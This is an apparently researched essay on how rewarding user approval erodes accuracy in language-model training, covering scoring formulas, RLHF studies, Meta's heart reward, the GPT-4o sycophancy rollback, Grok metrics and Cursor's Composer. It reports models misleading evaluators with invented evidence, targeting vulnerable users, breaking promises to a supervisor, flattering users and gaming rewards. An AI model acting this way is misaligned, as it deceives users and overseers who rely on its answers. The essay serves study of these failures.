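Their explanation concerns the accuracy signal. Guessing raises a model's expected score whenever "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". Removing approval from a reward would therefore not stop a model from guessing if the accuracy signal graded answers the same way.

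A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −k, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is more than 0 when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 50% sure. With k = 9, the threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating a confidence threshold t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This is the same rule, with k = t/(1 − t).

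Now suppose users like definite answers, so that any definite answer earns an approval bonus b, whether it is right or wrong. The average reward for a guess becomes p − k(1 − p) + b, and guessing pays when

p > (k − b) / (1 + k)

With k = 1 and b = 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If b is greater than k, guessing always pays.

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its confidence always matches its real chance of being right. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers 500 questions and gets 125 wrong. If the bonus lowers the threshold to 0.3, it answers 700 and gets 245 wrong. The extra 200 answers include 80 right ones and 120 wrong ones.

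In a weighted sum, if definite answers score d higher on approval than "I don't know", the bonus is b = wd / (1 − w), measured in units of the accuracy score. With d = 0.6, a w of 0.4 produces the bonus of 0.4 in the example. When w exceeds 0.625, b is greater than 1, so with k = 1 the model scores highest by answering every question. An approval weight that doesn't look extreme can therefore cancel a sensible penalty for errors.

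This effect is smaller when users notice errors. Suppose they add 0.4 to the reward for a right answer and subtract 0.2 from the reward for a wrong one. With k = 1, the threshold is then 0.46, close to the original 0.5. The bonus does the most harm on questions where users can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

There is little direct evidence of how large the bonus is in practice. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, lists training on human feedback as a cause of overconfidence because it rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matches its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. Neither source isolates the effect of users' approval, because reinforcement learning can change a model's confidence for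 other reasons. Kalai and colleagues also note that training on human preferences has reduced some kinds of false statement, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### An experiment on paying for definite answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the marking scheme itself much more directly. The researchers used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, giving it retrieved documents to consult. They gave a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −1, and varied the reward for "I don't know".

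A lower reward for "I don't know" has the same effect as a bonus for definite answers. If "I don't know" earns −0.5, adding 0.5 to all three rewards changes no comparison between them and gives 1.5, −0.5 and 0. This is the scheme above with k = 1 and b = 0.5. The table gives the results on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, with the thresholds that the formula predicts:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Equivalent bonus b | Predicted threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
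|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the model declines to answer less often and makes more mistakes as the bonus rises. With a bonus of 1, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, and the model almost stops saying it.

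According to the formula, raising the bonus from 0 to 0.5 should add answers with a 25–50% chance of being right. Instead, it added 7.5 percentage points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of right ones, so only about one in eight of the extra answers was right. The model may have misjudged how likely its answers were to be right, but the comparison is between separately trained models, so some of the difference could be chance.

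On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 for "I don't know" declined to answer 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The model trained with a reward of −1 for that response was wrong on nearly all of them. This second model was more accurate overall, but it tended to make up answers when it lacked the relevant knowledge.

This experiment isolates the effect of rewarding definite answers, because only the reward for declining changed. But the researchers set the rewards themselves, so the results can't show how large a reward users' approval would add. Wei and colleagues also compared their method with standard training on preferences. Averaged over four benchmarks, preference training raised the Llama model's share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 57.8% without retrieved documents, but lowered it from 54.1% to 49.6% with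 them.

### Persuading the evaluator

Anyone who rates an answer can be wrong about it, so a model can earn approval either by being right or by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to seem right. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The experiments trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on Chatbot Arena votes or on people's judgements of such arguments. In the second, the model wrote a program and received a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

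Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct. Correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose, and people accepted many more wrong outputs:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
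|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. This happened even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

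Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the original rewards. This comparison best isolates the approval signal because it keeps the tasks and the general method but rewards being right instead of looking right. However, only the reading experiments used rewards learned from people. The programming reward was an incomplete accuracy check, so that result shows what happens when wrong programs can pass a check as easily as they can fool a hurried person.

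These findings are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the original code and experiments. They argue that many of the results may be largely due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the numbers in the table are weak evidence of how strongly ordinary training produces this behaviour.

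Williams and Carroll (2024) had earlier studied the same incentive directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical uses of chat models. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

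The problem is hard to find when a model targets vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user.

The reward in these experiments came from user approval, so they isolate that signal better than most studies do. But because the users were simulated, the experiments show that a model can learn to exploit users who reward manipulation, not how many real people would reward it. They also don't show how much an accuracy term would help. A fact-checker might catch a false claim about medicine but miss flattery or emotional pressure that contains no false statement.

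### Learning what the grader wants

Beyond a few persuasive tricks, a model may also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever its users or developers want. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. The July paper is from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety.

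The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as training manuals and meeting transcripts, which implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to give users a different preference because a model that learned only the grader's might treat it as the users' preference too.

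They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less across versions. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

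Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

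In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify a regulatory report.

Højmark and colleagues also compared models before and after training that encouraged cheating on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred code style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model. Training that rewards cheating can therefore increase reward-seeking, but how much depends heavily on the model.

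These results do not show the effect of user approval on its own. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, so it was closer to an accuracy signal, and users were one of the parties whose wishes the model overrode. The method was also least reliable for users. When the researchers trained a model to please users above all, it still appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four evaluations, which they attribute mainly to weak training of that model.

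The results still matter for a combined reward because they suggest that a model can learn to pursue whatever produces the score. If approval is part of the score, the model could learn to flatter and persuade users. Raising the weight on accuracy would reduce that incentive but would not necessarily make the model value truth. The late version of o3 broke its promise less often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it had learned the opposite. So a developer who sees honest answers in testing would also need to know whether the model gives them when it expects no one to check.

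## What happened in systems that rewarded user approval

Meta and OpenAI have trained chat models on the reactions of real users, and both described the results in 2025. Meta ran a controlled test and disclosed its reward weights. OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update within days of releasing it, but did not disclose its reward weights. Neither company reported how the training affected the accuracy of its model's answers.

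### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. Of the signals they compared, hearts had the strongest positive link to retention. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

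Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing, and people often leave one as they finish a chat. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers built a dataset of a million messages in which a tenth had hearts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict from the conversation so far whether a message would get one.

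Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, this reward model never compares two answers to the same prompt. A heart may reflect the latest message, an earlier one or the user's good mood, and the training data don't show which. Still, given one hearted message and one without a heart, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

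Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three versions, while the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They trained each version with repeated rounds of best-of-N, generating four answers per prompt and updating the model on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty.

None of the three rewards measured accuracy alone. The helpfulness model was trained on annotators' comparisons of answers, including answers to reasoning problems, so correctness affected its scores only to the extent that it influenced the annotators.

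The weights also worked differently from w in a weighted sum, because each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts. The heart model scored answers to ordinary users' prompts, and if a cheerful answer in that set contained a false claim, no second score lowered its reward. The other rewards could discourage such answers only indirectly, through the parameters that all prompts share. Habits can also spread through those parameters. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, in 2026 OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for one optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

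### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results of this test with scores on fixed sets of prompts:

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
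| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta assigned users at random and trained the versions identically apart from the heart weight, so the test is good evidence that rewarding predicted hearts produces more hearts. The size of the effect is less certain, because a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller increase and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

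Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions held on every prompt, annotators would be expected to prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time. The gap of 0.07 at a heart weight of 0.1 corresponds to about 52%.

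Helpfulness fell even though it generally correlated positively with hearts. The researchers attribute the fall to a limited optimisation budget, since effort used to raise one score is not available for the others. Hearts and safety tended to conflict more directly. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the heart model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to contain it.

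A read-through of the answers showed that the main change was in tone. The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about the same length as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because people leave hearts at the end of conversations they have enjoyed. The heart model therefore rewarded "bye", even though saying it didn't make a conversation better. At a heart weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes replied to unclear messages by saying goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at 0.1, although "bye" was already almost three times as common as in the baseline.

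Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention, and the model trained on them ended conversations early. A correlation among existing users doesn't guarantee that a model trained to get more hearts will retain more users. The study reports no retention figures for the three versions, so it doesn't show whether the version trained on hearts did.

It also does not report their factual accuracy. The researchers read through hearted messages and noticed that some were factual answers that users seemed to take as correct. However, the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They recommend using its score to approve new versions only alongside separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness score might have fallen partly because answers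 became less accurate, but abrupt farewells and missing follow-up questions might equally explain the drop.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it completed the release the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. According to the company, the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

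In one example that users posted, the model told someone who had stopped taking medication and reported hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Such posts show how bad the worst replies were, but not how common. OpenAI's detailed account, published on 2 May, also doesn't give a rate of sycophancy before or after the update.

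The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of user feedback, changes to the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The combined model also generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and chat performance. The company then gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

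Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers produced many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the user test, people preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

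The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it. These accounts differ on how clearly the company had been warned, but both could be true if staff discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result.

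The user test and the public reaction can be consistent. A person comparing two answers may prefer the more flattering one, yet may still object after a weekend of being told that every idea is brilliant. Short tests of individual answers are poor at detecting this fatigue, and they can't reveal harm to someone who never tires of the praise.

### What caused the sycophancy

According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. This is plausible, since new signals dilute existing ones and training can amplify a preference for agreement.

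But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it because the company has not published the weights or said what the primary signal measured. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model with only that reward removed, and it has not reported doing so. The published account does establish that OpenAI added a thumbs-based reward, made other changes at the same time, launched the model after favourable user tests and then withdrew it.

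Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several teams inside the company examined HH and reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This is evidence that user feedback played a role, since the teams could see the training data, but it is a reported internal finding without figures.

Other evidence suggests that the thumbs reward was not the whole cause. OpenAI restored a version called GG from late March, before the April update added that reward. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

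User feedback could still have contributed to GG's behaviour, because OpenAI was already training on it in other ways. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it generally used to teach models its principles. It also admitted that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes another source of user approval. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the responses that users chose in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day, according to people involved in the training. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because users liked the model, although some staff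 warned that overusing them could make it unsafe. OpenAI's May account mentions side-by-side preferences only as a way of testing models, so it neither confirms nor rules out that GPT-4o was trained on them.

The system prompt is another possible cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI says changing the prompt on Sunday night removed much of the harm. But this doesn't show that the original prompt caused the problem, because new instructions can also suppress a tendency that comes from training.

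A critical brief from Georgetown Law describes the episode as reward hacking, which fits OpenAI's account. Its claim that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction goes slightly further than the published evidence, which mentions a new signal but not its weight. The brief also points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and shorter safety testing before the launch, which may help explain why nobody stopped the release but don't explain why the model became more agreeable.

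On his blog, Interconnects, Lambert argues that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues made the same conjecture, but the GPT-4o case can't test it because OpenAI published no comparison with ratings from people who had not written the prompts.

### Promises after the rollback

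OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Most of these measures concern the decision to release a model, and a company could adopt all of them without changing the reward.

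OpenAI addressed the reward more directly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the statement it issued during the rollback, saying that it was revising how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It did not disclose what it had changed. Georgetown Law had noted in July that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

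Long-term satisfaction should be a better signal than an immediate thumbs-up, because users have had time to discover some mistakes. But it is still a form of approval, and a user who never discovers a mistake will remain satisfied. Heavy use can also mislead a company that measures satisfaction by how often people come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, but in either case frequent return is weak evidence that the chatbot is helping.

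Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users complained that it was cold. According to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

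According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later said that while developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 it had considered feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The newer models let users choose a friendlier style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. These options need not make answers less truthful, because a warm reply can still correct the user. OpenAI may also have considered the feedback without using it as a reward.

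### Grok 4.1 and its successors

Unlike the GPT-4o case, there are before-and-after figures for Grok 4.1, a chat model that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released in November 2025. xAI announced in *Grok 4.1* (2025) that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. These qualities have no answer key, so xAI used other AI models to score them.

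The company tested early versions on live traffic for two weeks. Evaluators who did not know which model was which preferred them to the previous production model 64.78% of the time. The version that reasons before answering ranked first on LMArena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

The tests of agreement and honesty went the other way. One test, which Sharma and colleagues had developed, adds a wrong suggestion to a factual question. For instance, a user asks which other element is in sodium bicarbonate and says that it might be nitrogen. The other test, MASK, first gives the model an incentive to lie, then asks for its belief in a neutral setting and checks whether the two answers conflict. The table shows the results from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025):

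| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.1, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| MASK dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The sycophancy rate roughly tripled. The dishonesty rate rose less, from 0.43 to 0.46, and with about 1,000 questions that difference could easily be chance. xAI nevertheless says that training the model to be honest and less sycophantic reduced both problems. That may be true compared with the same model before this training, but the card doesn't include that comparison.

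Although Grok 4.1 became more agreeable, xAI reports that it made fewer factual errors than Grok 4 Fast, an earlier model, when using web search to answer real users' requests for information. A model can get better at looking up facts while becoming more likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion.

These figures can't isolate the effect of user approval either. xAI trained the model with human feedback, checkable rewards and scores from other models, but didn't publish how it weighted them. The announcement mostly emphasizes AI judges, whose scores may or may not reflect what users like. In the live comparison, evaluators preferred the new model overall, but they may have liked its prose or emotional tone without noticing that it agreed more often.

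The next results suggest that training on human feedback did not make the rise inevitable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) repeated the wrong-suggestion test and found that the model changed its answer at a rate of 0.04, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4. In a separate automated audit, the share of cases in which the model validated a user's persistent delusions was 0.04 for Grok 4, 0.08 for Grok 4.1 and 0.02 for Grok 4.20. xAI had trained Grok 4.20 on "human and synthetic reward signals" and had used an AI judge to lower the reward for harmful tendencies such as sycophancy.

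A third test showed almost no improvement. xAI took questions from real conversations and paired versions in which users held opposite beliefs, such as that aliens are real or that they aren't. Grok 4 gave substantially different answers to the two users in 36% of pairs, and Grok 4.20 did so in 35%. Some differences may be harmless, such as explaining the same evidence in another order. But the result shows that a model can learn to resist a wrong suggestion about chemistry while still adapting its answers to what users believe.

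xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04%, compared with 0.01% for Grok 4.5. The company had switched to an internal benchmark, so these numbers can't be compared with those from before the switch.

### Learning from what users do next

Some companies still use user feedback in training. Of these, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described its method in the most detail. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company releases a version of its coding model, Composer, collects users' responses, turns them into rewards and updates the model. The cycle takes about five hours.

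Cursor argues that simulated training can copy a computer well but not the person using it, so real users' responses give a more faithful signal. In user tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Before each release, Cursor runs the new version through separate coding tests to catch serious declines.

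Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a software tool incorrectly, and discarded examples could not earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Engineers noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward again.

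Jackson and colleagues see real users as a safeguard, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, raising it must produce a better model. This condition is easier to meet in programming than in general conversation. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, and by then a developer may have run the code, found the fault and removed the edit. The flu user, however, rates the advice before trying it.

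## Ways to stop accuracy being traded for approval

Some remedies remove the conflict between accuracy and approval, while others only change how much of one a developer gives up for the other. On the flu question, if a developer raises the weight on accuracy, the answer that agrees with the user stays just as popular, but its popularity counts for less. If the ratings came from users who had learned that antibiotics don't work on flu, that answer might stop being popular, which would remove the conflict.

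### A penalty on agreement

The most direct correction is to lower the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is r(y) − λA(y), with

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

As in the earlier formula, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its other answers. The penalty multiplies exp(βr) for each agreeing answer by exp(−βλ), which equals m₀/m₁. This makes the two averages equal, so agreement stays exactly as common as in the base model. If m₁ is already no larger than m₀, λ is 0 and the reward doesn't change. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy trained with this penalty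 is closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce.

For the flu question with w = 0.8 and β = 5, λ is about 0.10. False agreement then falls from 36% to 25%, the base model's rate. The other answers keep their relative proportions, so the tactful correction rises from 29% to 34%, the vague answer from 26% to 31%, and the blunt correction from 9% to 10%.

The guarantee is only relative to the base model, and 25% is still a lot of bad medical advice. A developer can lower that rate with a larger λ, but choosing λ amounts to choosing another weight. The penalty also leaves the vague answer more common than it was before training, because that answer doesn't count as agreement.

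To apply the penalty, a developer has to know that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. If the developer doesn't know whether the belief is false, the penalty would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. To detect endorsement, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language-model judge, a small classifier or a linear probe, which looks for a simple pattern in a model's internal activity. They warn that any such detector will be noisy, since answers can endorse a belief through selective framing, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

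In the flu example, suppose the detector misses half of the agreeing answers, perhaps the subtler half. When β is 5, the penalty reduces false agreement only from 36% to 31%. When β is 50, it reduces false agreement from 84% to 74%, and nearly all of what remains is the kind the detector misses.

A separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Average agreement then doesn't rise, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a probe's agreement score from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N.

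OpenAI used a related signal to train GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored the model's responses to representative conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. In an offline test, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

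These are large reductions, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and the card doesn't compare it with a GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy reward or give the reward's weight. Some users found GPT-5 cold, so the improvement may have reduced approval somewhat.

### Five terms instead of one

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that a single reward does not distinguish between two failures, abandoning a correct answer because the user claims authority and ignoring the evidence provided. Their training data separates the two. For each of 800 questions, they prepared two short passages of evidence that support opposite answers, and recorded how a model answered from each passage without pressure from a user. They then added a user who claims to be a student, a professional or a Nobel laureate and asserts one of the answers. When the evidence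 supports the opposite answer, a good model has to follow the evidence and disagree with the user, even if the user claims to be a laureate.

The reward has five terms. A separate language model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, calculates most of them by comparing the new answer with the one given without pressure. The table shows what each term does and how the most affected score changed when the researchers removed it from the training of Llama-3.1-8B:

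| Term | What it does | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Penalises contradicting the pressure-free answer | Shift between low and high pressure rises from 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Context fidelity | Rewards implying the pressure-free answer | Match with that answer falls from 0.18 to 0.09 |
| Position consistency | Rewards taking the side the evidence supports when the user asserts the opposite | Difference between answers to opposite evidence falls from 0.42 to 0.24 |
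| Agreement suppression | Penalises hedging and endorsing the user's opinion | Hedging and agreement rise from 0 to 0.29 |
| Factual correctness (maths and physics only) | Rewards implying the pressure-free answer | Match with that answer falls from 0.18 to 0.15 |

Removing a term mostly damaged the behaviour it was meant to control, which supports splitting the signal. However, the terms for context fidelity and factual correctness have the same formula, so on a physics question, removing one only lowers the weight on that formula. Neither term compares the answer with an outside source, so if the model's answer was wrong before anyone pressured it, the reward trains it to keep that answer.

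Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Mohsin and colleagues treat a higher match score as better in their main text, but in their appendix they describe it as a sign that the model ignores its evidence. When they checked the score on artificial answers in the appendix, fully sycophantic answers scored 0.75 and fully resistant ones scored 0.001.

Results on SycophancyEval, a test by Sharma and colleagues, are more informative because the test played no part in the training. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the trained models went along with it 16 to 17 percentage points less often. The rate for Llama-3-8B, for example, fell from 78.1% to 61.2%. The models improved on a kind of pressure absent from the training data, but all five still gave in more than half the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the models gave in up to 4 points less often. On another benchmark, they validated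 users less often but were no better at challenging a false premise or a user's moral framing.

Early in the project, the model also learned to exploit the reward by writing short, hedging replies that all scored about the same. Training stalled because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of replies. The researchers responded with a round of supervised training, a stronger KL penalty and a minimum reply length.

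The total is still a weighted sum, and Mohsin and colleagues chose the weights by comparing training runs. Splitting the signal makes it easier to see which behaviour each weight affects, but a developer still has to decide how much each behaviour matters. None of the five terms measures whether users like the answer. A company that also wanted to reward approval would have to add a sixth term and choose its weight. If that weight were large enough, the model would again earn the most reward by giving in to the user.

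### Ratings given after the outcome

Another approach is to change when people give approval. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an evaluator who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and the advice can distort that prediction. They therefore show evaluators a plausible outcome before asking for a rating. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so a language model simulates the outcome.

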